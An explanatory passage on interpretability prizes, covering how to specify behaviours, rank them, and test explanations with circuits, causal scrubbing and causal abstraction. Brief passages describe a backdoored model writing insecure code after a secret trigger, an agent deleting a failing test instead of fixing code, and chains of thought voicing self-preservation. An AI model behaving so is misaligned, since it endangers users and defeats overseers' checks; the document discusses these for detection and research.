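# Interpretability prizes and what a full explanation of a large model's main behaviours would require

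## What an interpretability prize asks for

An interpretability prize is money that a sponsor promises to whoever explains, to a stated standard, how a neural network produces its behaviour. The networks are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers create such a model by running a training procedure over a huge body of text, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The result is a file of numbers that works, but with no account of why. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the model's behaviour from the computations the network carries out. Dario Amodei described a practical goal for this work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), where he wrote that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, wants something like a brain scan for models that would catch a tendency to lie or to seek power.

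### Inside a language model

A network's numbers are either weights or activations. Training sets the weights (also called parameters), which then stay fixed for every input. The network computes its activations afresh for each input. For example, a unit with two inputs and the weights 2 and −1 computes 2×3 − 1×4 = 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4. With the same weights and the inputs 1 and 4, it computes −2, which many networks then replace with 0. A large model has billions of weights, so nobody learns much by reading them one at a time.

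A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has two halves. An attention block moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. Neither half overwrites what came before. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step as

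r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is what the attention block of layer i adds, m(i) is what the MLP adds, and r(i) is the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the total at the final position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then raises e to each score and divides by the sum, which gives probabilities. A token that scores two points more than another comes out about 7.4 times as probable. The software picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole process again.

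Some neurons, the units inside an MLP, have a function that is easy to state. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, Arora and colleagues picked out a neuron in layer 23 with the machine-written label "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Changing this one activation was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the name of the state in most cases.

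A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular combination of many neurons. In the best-known example, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models. When they increased its activation, the model began to mention the bridge in conversations about other things.

Features and neurons need not correspond one to one. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the much-discussed example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One hypothesis about their cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's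 Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) gives a toy example that fits five concepts into two neurons. Neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at 0 stands for "dog", A at 1 with B at 0.5 stands for "apple", and the five combinations together form a pentagon. However, "dog" and "heart" at the same moment can look like "apple". Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire disputed the superposition explanation in October 2026, arguing that the cat-and-car neuron simply detects V shapes, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

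If features do overlap, someone has to pull them apart, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Given a vector of activations x, it computes

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where W, b and c come from training and g, in the simplest version, replaces negative numbers with zero. Another set of weights then rebuilds x from f. The list f is much longer than x (eight times as long in the autoencoders that Arora and colleagues tested), but training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero on any one input. The few that remain are the candidate features. Amodei mentions one for "genres of music that express discontent", and a total of more than 30 million in a single mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The rebuilt vector never quite matches the original. Whatever the autoencoder misses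 goes into an error term that nobody can interpret, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use the word "fully".

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups then activate features that make the token "Austin" more likely. The researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

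A diagram like that is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by interfering with the network. Ablation means removing a part's activation, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see what changes. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version, setting the chosen features to negative values. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it stopped naming capitals. Patching means replacing an activation with one from another input. They ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they substituted those for the Texas features in the original run, the model answered "Sacramento".

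### Five things a judge has to fix

Suppose an entrant claims that a tool fully explains a model's top behaviours. A judge cannot decide whether the claim is right without knowing which model and which behaviours it covers, what form the explanation must take, how the explanation will be tested and what counts as a pass.

The model to be explained has to be a particular file of weights, because findings about one model do not always hold for another. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) whose output hardly depends on the subject of the question, but saw early signs that this holds less well in larger models. A tool that works on a small research model may be of little help in explaining the model a sponsor's customers use.

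For the purpose of a prize, a behaviour is a pattern in a model's outputs over a stated set of inputs, with a stated measure of the output. For example, "gives the right capital a higher score than any other city on these 225 prompts" qualifies, but "knows its capitals" does not, because it specifies neither the inputs nor the measure. If a prize asks for a model's "top" behaviours, someone must also have ranked them.

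An explanation could be a list of neurons, a labelled diagram, a computer program or a page of prose, and the choice is partly a trade-off between accuracy and legibility. Arora and colleagues' automatic search returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1. They then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful labels, which fell into six groups much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Shortening the list leaves out more of the computation but makes it small enough for a person to take in. The researchers concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

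The test is how the judge checks whether the explanation is true of the network, for example by ablating the parts it names or using it to predict outputs that the entrant has not seen. The pass mark is how well the explanation must do on the test and how much it may leave out. "Fully" cannot mean reproducing every behaviour exactly, because a copy of the weights would do that without explaining any of them.

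### Two verdicts on "The capital of France is"

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, offer an explanation of how a model completes this very sentence. Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, and 225 prompts that they built from 15 sentence templates and 15 countries. The account has three steps:

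1. A few attention heads in the later layers pick up the word "France" and copy it to the end of the prompt. Two of the model's 144 heads matter most.
2. An MLP amplifies what the more important of those heads has written, so that it stands out from the output of all the others.
3. The next MLP adds a vector that turns the running total away from "France" and towards "Paris".

To find the heads, Lv and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over prompts about various countries and checked how far the right capital's score fell. They also replaced the MLP's output in every layer with a weighted sum of what the attention heads and the earlier layers had supplied, plus a learned offset. The right capital's average score hardly changed, with the two versions of the model giving 13.08 and 13.15. The match was looser across all tokens, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.21.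 This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical.

Now give this work to two imaginary judges.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small |
| Behaviour | The score of the right capital on the 225 prompts | The probability of every possible next token on the same prompts |
| Form | A list of parts with a role for each | A procedure that yields the output |
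| Test | Patch each part and watch the right capital's score | Run the explanation in place of the network |
| Pass mark | The named parts have the largest effects | A divergence below 0.05 |
| Verdict | Explained | Not explained |

Neither judge is wrong. The strict judge could point out that most of the 144 heads have no stated role and that the divergence of 0.21 is more than four times the limit. But the limit is arbitrary. The substitution would have passed with a limit of 0.3, and Lv and colleagues call the divergence minimal.

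The choice of behaviour matters even more. GPT-2 small gives the right capital a probability of only 5.53% on these prompts and tends to continue with a "safe" word such as "not", as in "The capital of France is not Lyon". Lv and colleagues traced this to the last layer, where attention heads mix in common words and the MLP pulls the total towards an average token. Suppressing both effects raised the figure to 25.93%, which still leaves about three quarters of the probability on other tokens. An account of how the model retrieves "Paris" therefore covers a fairly small part of what the model does with this sentence.

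A test can also miss part of the mechanism. In Pythia-2.8b, another open model, Chughtai and colleagues found four mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. One consists of heads that attend to the words "has the capital city" and raise the scores of many cities, largely regardless of the country. These heads do much the same when France is replaced with Germany, so patching from one country's prompt to another's barely detects them. When the researchers patched the strongest of them, performance did not fall on average. Yet these heads help to explain why the model names a city at all. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier, much-cited study of how GPT-2 picks the right name in a sentence about John and Mary. That study measured the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", so it did not explain why the model expects a name there.

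### Prizes, grants, benchmarks and awards

Ways of funding research differ in how much the sponsor must settle in advance. An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever achieves a stated result. The British government set one up in 1714 for a practical method of finding a ship's longitude. The Archon X Prize for Genomics had terms specific enough to leave a judge little room for dispute. It offered $10 million to the first team to sequence 100 human genomes within 10 days, with at most one error in every 100,000 bases, at least 98% of each genome covered, and a cost of no more than $10,000 a genome.

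A grant pays for work before anyone knows how it will turn out, and the researcher keeps the money even if the idea fails. A benchmark scores every method on a fixed set of tasks. It stays in use for as long as people find it useful, and it need not involve money. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark on subject-verb agreement that tests whether a small circuit accounts for a model's choice between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The parents". An award such as a Nobel Prize recognizes finished work, which the committee need not have described beforehand.

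A sponsor can make grants or reward good papers without specifying a test and a pass mark, but an inducement prize in the strict sense requires both. A programme's name does not reliably show which kind it is. The $1 million prize from the AI company Martian combines grants with awards for completed work. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest, in which entrants predict a network's outputs from its weights, is closer to a strict inducement prize.

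Entrants have already won small contests of this kind. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) describes one that offered $8,000 in all for methods of finding trojans, hidden faults that the organisers had planted in an image classifier. No one has fully explained a large language model. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Tools have improved since then, but Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (October 2026) concluded that mechanistic interpretability is still very far from a solution. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised a narrower doubt that month, which Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He said that researchers may understand some of what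 a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture.

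## Which behaviours count as a model's top behaviours

A judge can write a behaviour as a pair (D, m). D is the set of inputs, weighted if some are more common than others, and m is the measure of the output. Changing either one gives a different behaviour, even if its everyday name stays the same.

### From a template to any text

For the behaviour "names a country's capital", a narrow set of prompts D might use the template "The capital of X is" and vary only the country. An explanation then has to show how the model gets from X to a city, but it can ignore how the model recognises that the sentence calls for a capital, because every prompt calls for one.

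Now let D be every place in a large body of ordinary text where the next word is a capital. One of these might be "After the talks the minister flew home to", with the country named three paragraphs earlier. The model has to find the country, predict that a city comes next and rank the capital above other cities. An explanation of the template covers only part of this. Martian gives two examples of the problem. The account of GPT-2's best-known circuit, which picks the right name in a sentence about two people, explains a template but not how the model resolves pronouns in realistic text. An account of how DeepMind's model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions fails when the task changes modestly.

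The widest choice of D is all possible text, including misspellings, computer code and prompts written to trick the model. There is no natural way to weight these inputs, so an average over them means little until someone chooses how much each input counts. A claim about every input avoids that choice but is much harder to support.

### Frequency, loss and harm

The simplest ranking is by frequency, the share of tokens or prompts on which the model uses a behaviour.

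Another ranking uses the model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, on about 10 million tokens with Pythia models of several sizes. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but they added little to the average, most of which came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

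A sponsor who cares about safety would rank behaviours by how much harm a failure would cause. The table uses invented figures to compare the rankings.

| Behaviour | Share of tokens | Loss on each (bits) | Added to the average loss (bits) | Harm from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a common word | 1 in 20 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | Almost none |
| Guessing a stranger's surname | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.009 | Small |
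| Stating a drug dose | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.00002 | Serious |
| Writing insecure code after a secret phrase | 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.000000001 | Possibly enormous |

Finishing words ranks first by frequency, predicting surnames by loss, and the secret phrase by harm. Ranking by loss favours whatever the model does badly. Nobody can predict a stranger's surname, so there may be little ability there to explain. It seems better to rank abilities by how much the average loss would rise without each one. Finishing common words would then probably return to the top. If every ability saves the same number of bits each time the model uses it, this ranking is identical to the ranking by frequency.

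A sponsor who ranks behaviours by how often they occur in samples of normal use could miss a dangerous one that is triggered by a secret phrase. Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training so that it writes sound code unless the prompt contains a particular string, in which case it adds a security hole. If one ordinary prompt in a billion contains the string, a random sample of a million prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. The behaviour would be near the bottom of the sponsor's list, if it appeared at all. But an attacker who knows the string can use it at any time, so the behaviour's frequency in normal use is a poor guide to its danger.

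People can rank behaviours by harm only if they already suspect that those behaviours exist. A sponsor can list the failures that people already fear or, as some contests do, plant a trigger in the model, but neither helps with a dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### Do abilities come in countable units?

All of these rankings assume that a model's behaviour divides into items that someone could count. Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory in which it does. They call the items quanta, meaning indivisible modules that each retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill. The theory has three assumptions:

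1. A model either has learned a quantum or has not, and its performance depends on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which predictions draw on the quanta follow a power law.

In symbols, the quantum of rank k helps with a randomly chosen token with probability

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. Suppose that a model has learned the first n quanta and that each one saves the same amount of loss wherever it applies. The loss that the model could still remove is then proportional to the sum of p(k) over all the quanta beyond n, which comes to roughly n^−α. If each quantum also takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to the size of the model. The loss therefore falls as a power of model size, which is what researchers see in practice. The fall looks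 smooth because it averages over a great many small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem built to have the right structure. It had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Small networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure.

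For language, the loss of the first six Pythia models fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that frequency falls as rank to the power −1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens and computed for each one the gradient, the direction in which training on that token would push the weights. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that a model probably uses the same machinery for them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.083. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with a range of other exponents. They used only the smallest Pythia model, and only tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly.

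They also said the riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than at one. Either most tokens depend on many quanta or learning is gradual.

Later work gives the theory mixed support. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits each token's loss among different directions of change in the weights. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the split curves recovered both the position of each digit and the skill of carrying, while grouping the plain loss curves recovered only the position. This is evidence that smooth curves can hide separate skills. However, the method marks a breakthrough at the point where a curve bends most sharply, and a fairly gradual curve has such a point too. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*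 (2024) offers a rival model, in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

Other researchers have criticised the assumption that quanta are independent of one another. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked nine models' performance on 91 tasks during training. Some tasks were simple (turn "run" into "running") and some were composite (turn "run" into "RUNNING"). The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and mostly reached it on composite tasks after the simpler tasks that make them up. The agreement between models disappeared when the researchers measured each task against the model's own best score.

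Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build this dependence into the theory. In their version, a model next learns the quantum with the highest value of p/κ, where p is how often examples require it and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the model already has. For example, a network that has to compute x⁸ may learn squaring first and then apply it repeatedly. They also trained networks on an artificial task in which composite questions build on simpler ones. When the composite questions were only 1.1 times as common as the simpler ones, the networks learned the simpler ones first. When the composite questions were five times as common, the networks learned most of them first, apparently without building on the simpler ones. Two models can therefore have the same abilities but build them from different parts, depending on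 their training data.

A prize for explaining "the top 1,000 behaviours" needs a way to count behaviours, and there is no agreed one. Arithmetic could be one behaviour or several hundred. Michaud and colleagues had to choose the number of groups themselves, and tried many values because they had no way to know the right one. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) adds that a model's skills often do not sit in separate parts that an engineer could cut out, so an entrant who explains one behaviour may have to explain machinery that it shares with many others. A sponsor could still publish a list and pay for explanations of the items on it, but would have to make some of the decisions about what counts as one behaviour.

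### How much the top behaviours would cover

Assume, purely for illustration, that a model has a million behaviours and that the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank. The share of use that the top n cover is then

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The bottom sum is about 14.39 and the top sum for n = 10 is about 2.93, so the ratio is about 20%. The other columns of the table use the steeper laws from Michaud and colleagues' work, again with a million behaviours.

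| Behaviours explained | Frequency ∝ 1/rank | Exponent −1.083 (predicted) | Exponent −1.24 (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 20% | 31% | 52% |
| Top 1,000 | 52% | 66% | 86% |
| Top 100,000 | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| Number needed for 90% | about 237,000 | about 83,000 | about 3,000 |

The bottom row matters most to a sponsor. The predicted and measured exponents differ by less than the measurement uncertainty, but the work needed to reach 90% differs by a factor of almost 30. So the present evidence doesn't show whether explaining most of a model's everyday behaviour would take thousands of explanations or many tens of thousands. The total number of behaviours is also a guess. If it were ten million instead of one million, with frequency still proportional to 1/rank, the top 1,000 would cover 45% rather than 52%.

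The table also makes an explanation look more complete than it is, because it counts each use of a behaviour separately. If a typical token depends on three independent behaviours, explaining 52% of uses fully explains only about 14% of tokens (0.52³).

### Who chooses the behaviours

Researchers usually choose which behaviours to explain, and they naturally choose ones that their tools can handle. A good candidate has a short prompt, a one-word answer and an obvious way to alter the input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that such a narrow scope may produce "cherry-picked" achievements. Martian likewise complains that researchers judge many results on hand-picked examples. This selection need not be dishonest. If a researcher tries 20 behaviours and publishes the three that worked, the published results may all be accurate, but readers cannot infer from them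 how well the tool would work on other behaviours.

A sponsor can remove the choice by drawing the behaviours at random after the entrants have submitted their tools. The sponsor would publish the model, the sampling rule, the test and the pass mark in advance, and entrants could not change their tools after submitting them. If a tool returned nothing for a behaviour, that would count as a failure. The number of draws can be modest. If a tool passes on all 300 of 300 draws, the sponsor can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of the behaviours in the pool, weighted by their chance of being drawn.

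If the sponsor draws behaviours in proportion to use, and a behaviour's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, about half the draws land on the top 1,000 behaviours out of the million. If every behaviour has an equal chance, only one draw in 1,000 does, and the test mostly covers rare behaviours. The first method suits a claim about everyday use, and the second suits a claim about the whole model. Neither would find the secret phrase, so a sponsor who worries about rare dangers needs a separate list for them.

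The pool can also bring the bias back. A pool written by people contains the behaviours that people have names for, while many entries in one produced by a clustering program may have no clear meaning. Liu, Sun and colleagues make this second criticism of the quanta that Michaud's method finds. A sponsor could avoid both problems by drawing passages of real text and asking entrants to explain the model's next token in each passage and in close variants of it. The behaviours would then lack tidy names, but entrants would no longer decide what is on the list.

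### Behaviour that takes many steps

So far the output has been a single set of next-token probabilities, which the network computes in one pass through its layers, called a forward pass. Many current uses of models don't fit this. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. An agent also runs programs, searches the web or edits files, and reads the results. Because the software picks each token at random, the same prompt can lead to quite different runs.

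Explaining each forward pass would not be enough to explain the whole run. If an explanation predicts each chosen token correctly 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting every token right in a chain of 5,000 is about 0.7%. Most of the errors would be harmless, such as "so" for "therefore", but one might occur at the step where the model settles on a wrong answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) argues that analysis of single passes is too fine-grained for reasoning models, so it analyses sentences instead. One of its methods blocks all later tokens from attending to a given sentence and measures what changes.

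*Thought Branches* (2025) argues that even a whole chain of thought is the wrong thing to explain, because it is only one of many the model could have produced. The method is to stop a chain partway, let the model continue it many times and compare the outcomes. Sentences in which a model expressed a wish to preserve itself had little effect on its final decision, though someone who read a single chain could easily have mistaken such a sentence for the reason.

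The pair (D, m) can be extended to cover these cases. D becomes a set of starting situations, each with a prompt, the available tools and the state of any files. The measure m becomes the probability that a run has some stated property, such as "the agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code". However, the judge can only estimate this probability by repeating the run. Distinguishing a rate of 4% from one of 3% with reasonable confidence takes about 5,300 runs of each version, and the judge may need a new batch for every part of the network named in an explanation. The situations also have to be repeatable, which Martian notes is hard when an agent works on somebody's own computer.

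The ranking of behaviours depends on whether the sponsor counts by token or by task. If the sponsor counts by token, an agent's most frequent behaviours are things like closing brackets and repeating file names. A decision to delete a test may take up a dozen tokens out of many thousands, so a sponsor who wants it on the list has to count by task.

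## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

Once a sponsor has specified a behaviour, a judge can start testing an explanation by checking whether each part it names is necessary or sufficient for that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a part necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. Both tests are complicated because networks contain spare parts and researchers can "remove" a part in several ways.

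### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Most of the standard tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across many such sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

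"Interpretability in the Wild" explains how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence as a three-step procedure: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The paper attributes this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which it groups into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
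| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same information, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
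| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces what one head sends along a chosen route and leaves its other effects unchanged. They then checked each role separately. For example, they passed the model's internal vectors for many names through the name movers' weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

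The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about where the first "John" is and one about which name it is. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, so that one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The average difference between the names' scores was close to

2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and t is the same for the identity signal (or 0 if that signal is about an unrelated name). With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16. The model then preferred "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

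When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, they expected the model to fail, but the score difference fell by only 5% because backup heads, some of which had previously done little, took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that this comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

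To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every attention head outside it with that head's average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. They then measured how well the model still did the task. The replacement removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information that a name belongs there. They left the MLPs untouched, although the model can't do the task without them.

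Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit and F for the average score difference. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model, which they measured as

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap between the circuit's performance and the model's was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. A cruder circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it looks better even though it leaves out half the heads.

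Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. A circuit is complete if it contains every part that the network uses for the behaviour, backups included. The test is that for every set of heads K within the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖ means "without". In other words, the circuit and the model should still match after both have lost the same heads. Suppose K is the three name movers. The whole model still scores about 3.4 without them, but a circuit that has no backups loses its main means of producing a name. The large gap exposes the missing heads.

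A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets of heads to remove, so Wang and colleagues could only try some of them. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when they built up sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference, so the circuit failed the completeness test. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and most had no obvious interpretation. The larger circuit was still an improvement on the 13-head circuit, which did about as badly on this search and also failed on the random sets.

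Minimality is the requirement that every named part is needed. For each part v, the researchers looked for a set K such that

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The set K is there because of the backups. Removing one name mover may change little until its substitutes are gone too. Every head passed, but the bar was low, since some changed the score by only about 1% of its original value. Other published circuits contain more padding. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

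Because backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed, a judge who removes one part at a time would underrate the name movers. An engineer who cut them out to disable the behaviour would find it almost unchanged. Backup heads are also a reason to be careful about calling a part "necessary", since the model may be able to do without a part it normally uses.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

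### Causal scrubbing

The circuit tests check which parts matter but not what each part computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a test that covers both and gives one number for the whole explanation. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each step.
2. The program picks a random input and starts at the network's output, working backwards.
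3. If a part matters according to the hypothesis, the program replaces its activation with one from another random input for which the corresponding step gives the same value.
4. If a part doesn't matter according to the hypothesis, the program replaces its activation with one from any random input.
5. The program repeats this back to the input, so that a single run combines pieces of many inputs, and averages the performance over many runs.

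Suppose a network has to decide whether either of the first two numbers in a list is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the answers, and part C is irrelevant. When the network runs on the list 5, 6, 7, a test of this hypothesis can replace A's activation with the one from 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, but not with the one from 2, 9, 9. It can replace C's activation with one from any list. If the hypothesis is right, none of the permitted swaps should make the network perform worse.

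Redwood Research preferred resampling, which replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input, to setting the activation to zero or to its average. A part may supply a steady background level that later layers need, even if it carries no information about the question. Setting it to zero removes that level and so tests a damaged network. Resampling keeps what is typical of the part and removes only its connection with the current input.

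The main trial used a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced, like (()()), or unbalanced, like)(. The researchers had three hypotheses about it:

- Three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens.
- The first two heads get their information from the opening symbol and from an earlier head that computes the proportion of open brackets.
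- The third head works by checking the depth of nesting at every position, reading from right to left.

The score is 100% if the scrubbed network performs as well as the original and 0% if it performs as badly as a network evaluated against shuffled labels. The first and second hypotheses together scored 88%, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%. The full version combined up to 51 different inputs in one run.

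The score fell as the explanation became more detailed, because each added detail permits more swaps that could expose an error. If a prize set a pass mark of 80%, an entrant with all three hypotheses would fail but could pass by deleting one, so the rules also need to set a minimum level of detail.

Redwood Research then tested the usual account of how a two-layer model performs induction, which means predicting B after A when A was followed by B earlier in the text. This account recovered only 35% of performance. Allowing information to flow along several more routes raised the figure to 86%.

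A high score doesn't prove that a hypothesis is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. The score can also be too high for an explanation that leaves out parts like the negative name movers. On sentences where the main heads are right, these parts only reduce performance, so ignoring them makes the rest look more effective than it is. As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis in whatever way lowers the score most.

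Few people have adopted the method. One of its authors, Buck Shlegeris, later wrote that it makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive, and that its negative results helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a general theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a foundation for the whole field of interpretability. In this theory, an explanation consists of an algorithm with named variables and a map from the network's states to the values of those variables. The explanation is correct if changing the network has the same effect, when translated by the map, as making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

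To add 17 and 25, people add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test whether a language model does this too. The researcher picks out the activations that supposedly hold the carried digit and replaces them with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. Without the carry, the algorithm would answer 32 instead of 42. If the model also answers 32, that is evidence that it uses the same algorithm. The share of such swaps in which the model and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

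In symbols, let L be the network, H the algorithm and i a change to the network. The map τ translates states and the map ω translates changes. The theory requires that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H with the change ω(i))

for every change i that the maps cover.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small network for which this holds exactly. The network receives four bits and determines whether "Are the first two bits equal?" and "Are the last two bits equal?" have the same answer. One hidden unit computes the first bit minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. These two units have equal values exactly when the first two bits are equal, so the map reads "equal" when their values match. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the answers are yes and no. If a researcher replaces the two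 units' values with those from an input that starts 0, 1, the answers become no and no, and the network's output changes from "different" to "same".

The resampling in causal scrubbing is the same kind of change as the intervention in causal abstraction, but causal abstraction also needs a map from the activations to the value of a variable. Researchers have to propose both the algorithm and where in the network to look for it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong candidates may miss the real structure.

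### Four axioms and a small logic solver

A judge also needs to know how closely the explanation must match the network at each step. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four axioms for explanations that cover everything a network does. The explanation is a program with one step for each layer or other component. A function α translates activations into the program's symbols, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations.

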